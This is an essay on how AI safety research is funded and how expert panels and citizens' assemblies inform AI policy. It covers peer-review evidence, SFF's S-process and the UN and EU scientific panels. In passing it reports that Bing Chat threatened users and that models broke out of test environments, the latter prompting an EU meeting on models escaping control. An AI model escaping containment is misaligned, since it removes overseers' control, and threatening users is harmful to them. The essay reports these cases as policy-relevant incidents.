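Even when donors disclose their funding, they still choose which research to support. Public science agencies mostly leave that choice to expert review, in which people with tested knowledge of a subject assess proposals before anyone decides what to fund. AI safety donors could do the same, but it is hard to know whether the research would improve. Nobody seems to have let outside reviewers and a donor's staff choose from the same AI safety proposals and then followed the results, so the best evidence comes from medicine.

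### What reviewers' scores predict

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores each application from 0 (best) to 100 by ranking it against others the same committee reviewed, and funds applications roughly in order until the money runs out. Among 137,215 grants it made between 1980 and 2008, grants with scores about ten points worse produced 7 per cent fewer papers, 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents building on the work. The comparison is between scientists in the same field and year with similar publications, earlier grants and institutions, so the reviewers probably saw something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

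Scores are a much poorer guide to any single grant. The average grant led to 291 citations, so a 15 per cent difference is about 44 citations, but the standard deviation was 574. Grants with the same score often ended up hundreds of citations apart. Lab Manager describes a more critical reanalysis by other researchers, which covered 102,740 of these grants, all with scores of 20 or better. Within that range, scores barely separated the more productive grants from the less productive ones. By then the NIH was funding only about the top 10 per cent of proposals, so its committees were making their hardest choices among proposals whose scores were least informative.

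Neither analysis covers rejected proposals, which had no grant to produce results. Reviewers may be good at spotting hopeless proposals but bad at ranking good ones. Consistent with this, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer-research applications under NIH procedures, with several reviewers reading each one, and found that reviewers of the same application agreed no more closely than reviewers of different applications. But the NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the experiment didn't test whether reviewers agree about bad proposals.

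Averaging several reviewers' scores can remove some of the noise. If two reviewers' scores for the same proposals have a correlation of r, the averages from two separate panels of k reviewers should have a correlation of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.2, this gives 0.43 for panels of three and 0.33 for panels of two. In December 2025 the US National Science Foundation cut its minimum number of outside reviews from three to two and made panel reviews optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. Reviewing takes a lot of time (the foundation gathered 231,000 reviews of 49,600 proposals in 2015). The change saves some of that time, but it makes the result depend more on who happens to read a proposal.

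### Unusual proposals

Averaging causes a different problem for new ideas. At a leading American medical school, 142 researchers scored 150 short, anonymous proposals, which were assigned to them at random. They gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own specialty. The scores alone don't show that the reviewers were wrong, since many new ideas fail and specialists notice flaws that others miss. Still, a funder that wants to support risky new ideas would have to correct for the lower scores they receive.

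Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that funding agencies typically use a simple average of reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores. Suppose one proposal gets 7, 7 and 7 out of 10, and another gets 10, 8 and 2. The first averages 7 and the second 6.7, so the first is funded. If each reviewer had a budget instead, the one who gave the second proposal a 10 could fund it.

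The choice of reviewers matters at least as much as how a funder combines their scores. A panel of alignment researchers would have approved more of Musk's 2015 grants than the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 would have, but its members would also have been judging whether their own field deserved money.

### Famous applicants

Expert reviewers are also influenced by status. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who also co-wrote the study. Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had more than 54,000 citations, while Inoua, one of his former doctoral students, had 42 (*Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*). Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the paper, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name.

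The reviewers all judged the same paper. Of those who saw Smith's name on it, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw Inoua's. Smith's name also made researchers more willing to review the paper.

Ahujaa (2022), in *The system of peer review tends to favour established names and institutions*, mentions the possible defence that prizes are one sign of quality and so a reasonable shortcut. But an editor can see that an author has a Nobel prize without asking a reviewer. If the reviewer recommends the paper partly because of the prize, and the editor then treats the recommendation as further evidence on top of the prize, the editor counts the prize twice. The official in the earlier example made the same mistake by counting organisations that only repeated the famous investor's view.

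Huber and colleagues consider it a minimum requirement for unbiased review that authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. This is harder to arrange for a grant proposal than for a finished paper, because a proposal has to show that the applicants can do the work. Nakamura and colleagues (2021) removed identifying details from 1,200 NIH applications. This roughly halved the gap between the scores of Black and white applicants, because white applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores stayed about the same. Reviewers could still sometimes guess who had applied.

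Reviewers could probably guess who wrote an anonymous proposal more often in AI safety, where a few groups work on each method and post their ideas online before applying for money. A funder could still get some of the benefit of anonymity by having reviewers score the idea without names, then showing them the names and asking only whether this team can carry it out. That wouldn't suit grants that back people rather than an idea, like Open Philanthropy's early ones to Redwood Research. Hiding names also can't correct a donor's choice of topics, because reviewers only see proposals that fit the call.

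### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) combines outside evaluation with a donor's own choice, using a method it calls the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* outlines the method, and the announcement of SFF's 2025 grants gives more detail.

An applicant normally needs a Speculation Grant before the main evaluation begins. According to Manifund, any one of about 40 people can approve this quick payment, and each has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses these people, so the donor has some influence at this stage.

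Evaluators then read the applications. For each one, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve usually slopes down, because a group's first $100,000 might pay its only researcher while its tenth $100,000 might pay for a bigger office. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much the donor values letting each one direct another dollar. Everyone can revise their curves as the evaluators discuss the applications, and software simulates where the money would go.

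In a simplified example, a donor lets Ana direct $300,000 and Ben $100,000. Ana rates the first $200,000 for a laboratory at 5 points per dollar, anything beyond that at 2, and money for a policy institute at 3. She gives the laboratory $200,000 and the institute $100,000. Ben rates the institute at 4 and the laboratory at 1, so he gives his $100,000 to the institute. Each organisation gets $200,000. If the donor moves $200,000 of Ana's budget to Ben, the laboratory gets $100,000 and the institute $300,000, although neither evaluator's ratings have changed.

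The fund also creates a simulated evaluator by averaging everyone's curves with equal weight. Donors can then adjust the amounts, and they always make the final decision.

This lets a minority of evaluators back a project that the others don't want. For example, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve evaluators worked in three groups, the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The Freedom Track recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Main Track recommended $46,000, and the Fairness Track and the simulated average recommended nothing. The research group FAR AI had broader support, and $676,000 of its $919,000 came from the simulated average.

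Two of the six Main Track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, ran MIRI. Nearly all of MIRI's money came from a different track, so they don't seem to have used their position to fund it. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who know the work best often run organisations that need grants.

### The 2026 round

The fund recommended $63 million for 115 grants in its main 2026 round. It had expected the Freedom Track's three evaluators to direct between $2 million and $4 million. They directed $31.2 million, more than twice as much as the Main Track's evaluators ($13.5 million). A track's budget depends largely on how much the donors want to follow its evaluators' recommendations, so the donors probably liked what those three proposed.

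Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, can also refuse to pass on grants that evaluators recommend, and is most likely to do so when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that SFC hadn't carried forward some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. According to Manifund, he also said the process had caused delays, confusion and "backlash from some Evaluators". SFC says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, or to work with people who spread calls for violence. In October the fund withdrew a recommendation it had already announced, because it objected to the researcher's public statements.

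SFC had asked other organisations for advice on the disputed grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC invited organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding to give a positive or negative opinion on 30 to 35 proposed grants, or to abstain. Nine took part, and four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC first told evaluators that the panel voted on grants and could veto them. It now says that this was a mistake, that the panel had no vote, and that Ashkie takes responsibility for the confusion.

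The panel added knowledge of the field but also had conflicts of interest. Three of the four named members had received recommendations from the fund in 2025, and such organisations may compete for money with the applicants they assess. SFC usually tells evaluators how many opinions were positive or negative but not who gave them. Anonymity lets members speak freely but prevents evaluators from checking whether an objection came from a rival.

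One of the 2026 evaluators criticised the process in an essay, *SFF is very suboptimal*. The fund had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but it took much longer. The estimate included one hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. The essay writer read no application in full, and said that evaluators often relied on AI summaries. Some evaluators misunderstood their own curves. One evaluator set every applicant's curve so that money beyond $1.7 million was worthless, then changed some of the curves after the essay writer objected. A commenter who thought he might be that evaluator said the figure made more sense in context.

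The fund's staff replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals and could divide up the rest, and that Speculation Grants had already paid some applicants quickly. Another evaluator from the same round endorsed the criticism. The evaluator who wrote the essay still guessed that the fund's choices produced more than half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. The fund is unlikely to improve on this one person's estimate, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards, whereas the NIH's scores could be compared with later papers and patents.

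### Staff, open calls and governments

Staff-led funders avoid some of these problems. Employees can follow a research group for years, while SFF's evaluators change from round to round and many are doing the job for the first time. Staff can also act quickly, as Coefficient Giving did with Jacob Tsimerman's institute. But a good researcher may miss out on funding if Coefficient's staff have never heard of them. Staff also have to work within the donors' limits. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, for a time wouldn't support work on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Until it reversed that decision, even staff with more expertise couldn't have funded such work with its money.

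Open calls give unknown applicants a better chance, but they usually take longer. These are typical or recent times for several kinds of programme:

| Programme | Time to a decision |
|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, grants of up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Impact, career grants of up to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| Coefficient Giving, open call for training and fieldbuilding | Up to 3 months |
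| SFF, 2026 main round | About 5 months after the deadline |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call on trustworthy AI | No awards announced more than 5 months after the deadline |
| Australian Research Council, Linkage Projects | 6 months after a committee had chosen |

A five-month wait for a decision can leave an AI research proposal out of date. A team that proposes in April to test the latest models may find in September that newer ones have replaced them, or that someone else has done the work. Rejected applicants also need time to look for other funding. A $10,000 grant hardly justifies a large panel, because the reviewers' time could cost more than a bad decision would. A few weeks of outside review would cost little relative to a $10 million grant.

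Public programmes must answer to governments, but this doesn't always make their decisions easier to understand. Times Higher Education's *Grant vetoes add to delays and confusion for Australian research* (2026) reports that an Australian minister blocked research projects and declined to explain why. Voters can punish a government for this, but the rejected scientists learn no more than applicants rejected by SFF, which gives them no feedback. The US National Science Foundation does give reasons, although its new rules limit the panel summaries for unsuccessful applicants to between three and five sentences.

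A donor could combine these methods by letting staff make small or urgent grants alone, sending large ones to outside reviewers, and publishing its reasons whenever it overrules the reviewers. This would help only if the reviewers were truly independent. They would also need to work separately at first, because one persuasive person can determine many of a panel's decisions, as Dario Amodei probably did on the panel that distributed Elon Musk's 2015 gift.

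### Lotteries among good proposals

If reviewers can reject bad proposals but can't rank good ones, a funder could choose among the good ones at random. In 2026 the new platform grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million in grants. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received money. The platform could instead have chosen 33 of the 91 by lottery.

The better reviewers can tell the 91 endorsed proposals apart, the more quality a lottery would lose. Suppose that quality and reviewers' scores both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of r. The 33 proposals with the highest scores would then be better than the average endorsed proposal by about 1.03 × r standard deviations. If r is 0.5, the average winner would be better than about 70 per cent of the endorsed proposals. If r is 0.1, it would be better than about 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under a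 lottery. For medical grants, r seems closer to 0.1, at least when quality is measured by citations. When reviewers agree that a few proposals are outstanding, a funder can pay for those first and draw lots for the rest.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. In a survey of its applicants, 63 per cent accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants, but only 40 per cent accepted one for other grants. The British Academy began a lottery trial for small humanities and social science grants in 2022, and reported more applications and a more diverse group of winners. These results concern fairness and who applies, and no published trial seems to have shown whether lottery winners do better or worse research than the people reviewers would have picked.

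In a grant lottery, a famous name gives applicants no advantage in the draw, but it can still impress the reviewers who decide which proposals are good enough to enter. The donor also still chooses the topic.

### What more funders would add

Having several funders protects unusual work from one funder's mistakes. Suppose each funder has a 30 per cent chance of backing a good but odd proposal. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. But having several funders also makes it more likely that someone will fund a harmful project, such as an experiment that would help people misuse AI. If each funder has a 5 per cent chance of approving one by mistake, the chance that at least one of five does so is 23 per cent. It would help if funders told each other about such risks while deciding separately on everything else.

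AI safety has several funders, but they are not fully independent, because some of the same people are involved in more than one. Tallinn and Moskovitz pay into both SFF and Lightcone Commons. Nate Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated grants for SFF in 2025 and are now evaluators for Lightcone. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the board that advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety. A researcher who fails to convince these people at one fund may have to convince them again at another.

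Having many small donors can also help an organisation show that it doesn't depend on a billionaire or an AI company. Longview Philanthropy gave this as one reason to support its Emerging Challenges Fund, which had more than 2,000 individual donors, but it is now closing the fund. SFF encourages outside donations by promising to match them, and about 28 per cent of the money it recommended in 2025 was for matching. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists its evaluators' further suggestions for other donors. The list could bring in more money, but donors who follow it still rely on the same evaluators.

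Newer sources of funding are further from this circle. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund that supports people at any stage of their careers and accepts applications all year. In October Nvidia promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years to study the safety and security of AI agents. This computing power could support experiments that the established donors would turn down, although Nvidia has its own stake in AI.

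## Scientific panels and citizens' assemblies in AI policy

A government can ask a panel of specialists what AI models can do. Suppose a famous investor assures a minister that no AI model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. If she relies on that conversation, she may give his success more weight than his knowledge. If she passes the claim to a panel, he has to supply evidence, and people who have tested models for this danger can compare it with their own results.

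The investor's status can still matter if he can influence who sits on the panel or what it publishes. An open call for members makes it harder for the minister to appoint his friends, and balance rules keep one country or company from dominating. Declarations of interest show readers which members would gain from a conclusion. Publishing the evidence lets outside specialists check the panel's reasoning, and recording dissent keeps the chair from presenting a narrow majority as agreement. But balance can go too far, as it did when about half of Thabo Mbeki's AIDS panel denied established science that hardly any scientists in the field disputed.

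### Four kinds of expert body

After the AI summit of November 2023, the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*. The 96 experts who worked on the first full edition included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) calls the report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy.

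The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places through an open call, and no country may have more than two members. The General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 choices in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against them and called the selection "non-transparent", AP (2026) reported. The open call made clear who could apply, but not why the Secretary-General chose these 40.

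The EU's scientific panel advises the officials who enforce the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members in June. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or other European Economic Area countries, with no more than three from any one of those countries.

National AI safety institutes employ specialists directly. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that test advanced models and have no regulatory powers. In 2024 the British institute had dozens of researchers and about £100 million in funding, while the American one had around a dozen staff and $10 million. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI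 Standards and Innovation.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Output by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | A chair commissioned by Britain, and governments for the advisory panel | Interim report in 2024, full reports in 2025 and 2026 |
| UN panel | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | Preliminary report in July 2026, with the next report due for May 2027 |
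| EU panel | The European Commission | Advice to regulators, after two regular meetings and a special one |
| National institutes | Governments, as employers | Tests of models, research and technical standards |

These bodies aren't independent of one another. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. At least four other UN panel members and two other EU panel members contributed to the report's first full edition. If five experts each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and judge it separately, their majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If four of them follow the fifth, the majority will be right only 70 per cent of the time. An official who reads the same warning in three reports should therefore check whether different people reached it from different evidence.

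### Experts with a stake

The UN panel includes people who work for companies that develop AI. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over the expert Russia had nominated.

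The EU's stricter rule, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), bars panel members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one, in a way that could affect their independence. It also requires the Commission to publish their declarations of interest.

Excluding company employees could leave a panel ignorant of what happens inside unreleased models. The EU rules partly address this by letting three members ask for a public hearing with companies and others. A member leading a task can also request information from a company if a third of the panel agrees, though the Commission's AI Office decides whether to pass the request on. These powers let the panel use what companies know without giving their employees a vote, but the panel has to know what to ask for. National institutes face a similar problem when they have no legal power to demand a model for testing,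 because a company that dislikes their findings can stop cooperating.

The EU bars panel members from having ties to AI providers but not to philanthropists. Adam Gleave, a member, runs FAR AI, which Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund supports. Another member, Mantas Mazeika, has worked at the Center for AI Safety. Neither would profit from weak regulation, but such groups might find it harder to raise money if the panel found little danger. Members must declare anything that could reasonably appear to compromise them, so readers can at least check the declarations for these ties.

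Members of the UN panel disclose their interests too, but the public can't read the disclosures in its report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. They don't regard this as evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish each member's declaration and set up a committee that can make members step aside. (They also disclose that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.)

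### Consensus and dissent

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its preliminary report (2026) in about three months. The report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel's co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said findings needed broad scientific agreement to be included, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The report doesn't identify who disagreed with what. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, which is normal among 40 people from different fields.

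The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988, has a more developed method. Its authors discuss a claim until they agree or can describe their disagreement, and they use words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent. By contrast, the UN's AI panel writes that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A member who reads "may" as a 1 per cent probability and another who reads it as 50 per cent could both sign that statement.

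Requiring consensus can also hide the worst possibilities. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because scientists didn't understand them well enough to agree on a number. A reader who looked only at the range could have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case. Bommasani points out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a panel on AI could easily leave those risks out in the same way.

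Tucker and colleagues have the opposite worry, that the UN report gives too much space to catastrophic risk and too little to the harms of existing systems, in line with the research interests of some prominent panel members. A report can have both problems, since a panel can emphasise a subject and still describe it too cautiously. The choice of subjects depends partly on values, so the panel could publish how its members ranked the subjects and let outsiders object.

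Governments can distort a report as well. They approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, although the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. The UN AI panel's reports don't need government approval, which protects the findings but gives governments less reason to feel bound by them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could review and annotate the annual report.

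### Whether governments follow the advice

California's SB 53 cites the state's expert working group by name, but there are few such clear cases of international panels influencing policy. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, in time for the Paris AI summit, but it had no obvious effect on the US government. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

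The UN panel's report went to all 193 member states before their meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. In November, EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that a UN committee had voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, for a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI. The EU objected to the draft, although its members had supported appointing the panel. Governments may want the UN to give scientific advice but not to do more than that.

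The EU panel has the most direct legal route to a decision. If a majority of its members agree, it can send the AI Office a formal alert about a general-purpose model. On 9 October it held a special meeting on models escaping control, according to the European Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Given the timing, the panel may have prompted these questions, but the Commission had good reason to ask them anyway because both companies had admitted over the summer that models had broken out of test environments.

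The IPCC has had much longer to influence policy. Bommasani links its six main reports to climate agreements such as Kyoto and Paris, and a shared account of the science probably made those negotiations easier. Yet annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990, when the first report came out. They might have risen further without the IPCC, but its record suggests that agreement on the facts doesn't make governments accept the cost of acting on them. Its reports also take five years or more to produce, which is far too slow for AI.

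The Office of Technology Assessment, an expert body within the US Congress, began work in the 1970s. Its board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and its reports set out options instead of recommending one. The office's supporters credit a single study, of a computer purchase by the Social Security Administration, with saving $368 million, when its annual budget was about $20 million. In 1984 the office published a paper that was very sceptical of President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space, which angered the plan's supporters. Critics also complained that its studies took too long. A new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995.

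The office was closed despite its careful design. It depended on annual funding from the people it advised, and few voters would have noticed its closure. Congress could still consult experts afterwards, but more of them came from lobbying firms, companies and think tanks with their own funders. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists help legislators mainly by doing research for them, closing a public source of research made that help more valuable.

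### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, argues that AI has institutions that produce and summarise evidence but none that helps scientists reach a consensus on policy. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to take on the job. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, from many branches of the field. (He wrote the proposal before the UN panel existed.)

He suggests starting with cheap trials. A working group could meet throughout the year, the conference could invite papers that compare conflicting evidence, and organisers could survey researchers before and after a public debate. The group would begin with technical questions, such as which safety tests are reliable and which measurements should determine whether a law covers a model. President Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047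 partly because of a similar threshold. How much testing the law should require would remain a political decision.

Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists did too, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. The second point is plausible, since the specialists in *Expert Survey* disagreed least about testing and monitoring.

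His answer on industry influence is weaker. He thinks NeurIPS can manage it much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. A reviewer can step aside from a friend's paper and still judge others, but an employee of an AI company has a stake in nearly every question about regulating AI. The conference also depends on industry funding. A vote of all attendees would give companies influence in proportion to how many people they send, so a working group would need something like the EU's rule on membership.

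### The dispute over evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against making governments wait for scientific consensus before they regulate AI. They value evidence, but they think a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some dangers and helps companies delay rules.

Part of their case is that companies control much of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. If regulators need proof that such failures are dangerous before they can make a rule, and only Microsoft has the records, Microsoft can prevent the rule by withholding them.

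Evidence can also come too late. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and this record made engineers' warnings easier to dismiss. The UN panel describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which proof of a danger may arrive only when it is too late to prevent the harm.

Casper and colleagues also describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation by calling for more research. They single out *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an earlier article that Bommasani led, for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute the article, and people without such ties also want strong evidence before costly rules.

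The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study risks, and Bommasani's earlier article also supported incident reporting. They differ more on how sure a government should be before it takes expensive action.

How likely an accident must be before a government makes a rule to prevent it should depend on the cost of the rule. Suppose a reporting rule would cost companies $10 million and has a 5 per cent chance of preventing an accident that would cost $1 billion. The expected benefit is $50 million, so the rule is worth having, even though it will probably prevent nothing. A government that waited until the accident was more likely than not would reject it. If the rule cost $100 million, the same 5 per cent chance would not justify it.

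A low standard of proof also makes it easier for exaggerated risks to influence policy, a danger that Casper and colleagues' historical examples don't illustrate. Nobody has a measured probability for most AI disasters, and a donor or celebrity with a frightening story can make a 0.1 per cent risk seem like 5 per cent. In the example, that would make a $1 million benefit look like $50 million. Even without consensus, expert panels can help by reporting the range of estimates and the evidence behind each.

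### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Citizens' assemblies ask members of the public questions that no scientific panel can answer by calculation, such as how much risk people should accept in return for faster medical progress. Organisers usually send invitations at random, then choose among the people who accept so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The members hear from experts, question them, discuss the issue in small groups and make recommendations. Being rich doesn't improve anyone's chance of being invited. But people who dislike politics or can't spare the time are more likely to decline, and matching the group on age and education doesn't fully correct for this.

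In 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered the trade-off between an AI system's accuracy and its ability to explain its decisions, which engineers can't settle alone. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. Experts explained the technology and the law, and argued for each side. For medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, the jurors generally preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they cared at least as much about explanations, since a rejected applicant may want to challenge the decision.

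Britain's data-protection regulator helped commission the juries and drew on them while writing its guidance on explaining AI decisions, published in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance made considering context one of its main principles. This is fairly good evidence that the juries influenced the guidance, although the regulator's lawyers could have reached the same principle without them.

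Later assemblies on AI have had less obvious effects. In November 2023 the campaign group Connected by Data brought 11 people to events around Britain's AI safety summit, where they listened to speakers from companies, universities and charities. The participants called for a global body on AI that would include citizens and for training to help workers adapt. They weren't part of the official summit and had no power over what governments agreed there. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, gathered 60 randomly selected citizens over three weekends to discuss Europe's AI policy. By then the EU's governments and Parliament had reached a deal on the AI Act, so the citizens could at most affect how it was applied or later policy.

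Ireland's assembly on abortion had much better timing. Parliament had asked for its recommendations and set up a committee to consider them. In 2017 nearly two-thirds of the assembly's 99 members voted to allow abortion for any reason, and the next year 66 per cent of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. Politicians might have called the referendum anyway, since pressure for one had been growing for years. Still, an assembly on AI would be more likely to be heard if a legislature promised in advance to debate and respond to its proposals.

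### Whether the briefing decides the result

Sceptics object that whoever chooses the experts who brief an assembly can steer it. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found some support for this in a 2003 study of an Australian citizens' jury on a road through a rainforest. The jurors' views changed more while they were learning about the road than in the formal discussions afterwards. If briefings change jurors' views more than discussion does, whoever arranges them has a lot of power.

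The jury had only about a dozen members, and a change of mind after a briefing isn't necessarily manipulation. People who learn that a road is washing mud onto a reef ought to reconsider the road. To detect steering, researchers would have to give similar groups different briefings. Brodeur and colleagues did this on a small scale in their survey experiment on AI and the environment, and the one-sided texts clearly changed people's views, at least for a few minutes. An assembly's members have days to question witnesses from both sides, which should reduce the effect but may not remove it.

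Nobody seems to have fully tested how much the choice of witnesses affects a citizens' assembly on AI policy. Organisers could divide 120 randomly chosen people into two assemblies and ask both whether developers of advanced AI should need a licence. Safety campaigners would choose the witnesses for one assembly, and technology investors would choose them for the other. If support for licensing ended at 70 per cent in one and 40 per cent in the other, the choice of witnesses probably mattered a great deal. If both ended near 60 per cent, the objection that witnesses sway the result would be much weaker. Several pairs would be better, because one persuasive member could sway a single assembly.

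Until someone runs such a test, organisers can let opposing camps each nominate witnesses, publish everything the assembly members read, and allow those members to call their own witnesses. A scientific panel could check the factual parts of the briefing. The panellists' values might still affect which facts they thought worth including, so critics should see the briefing before the assembly meets.

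Choosing the question may give an organiser more power than choosing the witnesses. In October 2023 Meta sponsored a forum on AI chatbots, which researchers at Stanford ran with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants compared arguments for and against letting chatbots behave in various ways, such as remembering earlier conversations, and the researchers surveyed them before and after. Stanford's involvement makes it less likely that Meta slanted the materials. But the agenda was how chatbots should treat their users, so participants could have had fair briefings without ever discussing whether Meta should release its most powerful models.
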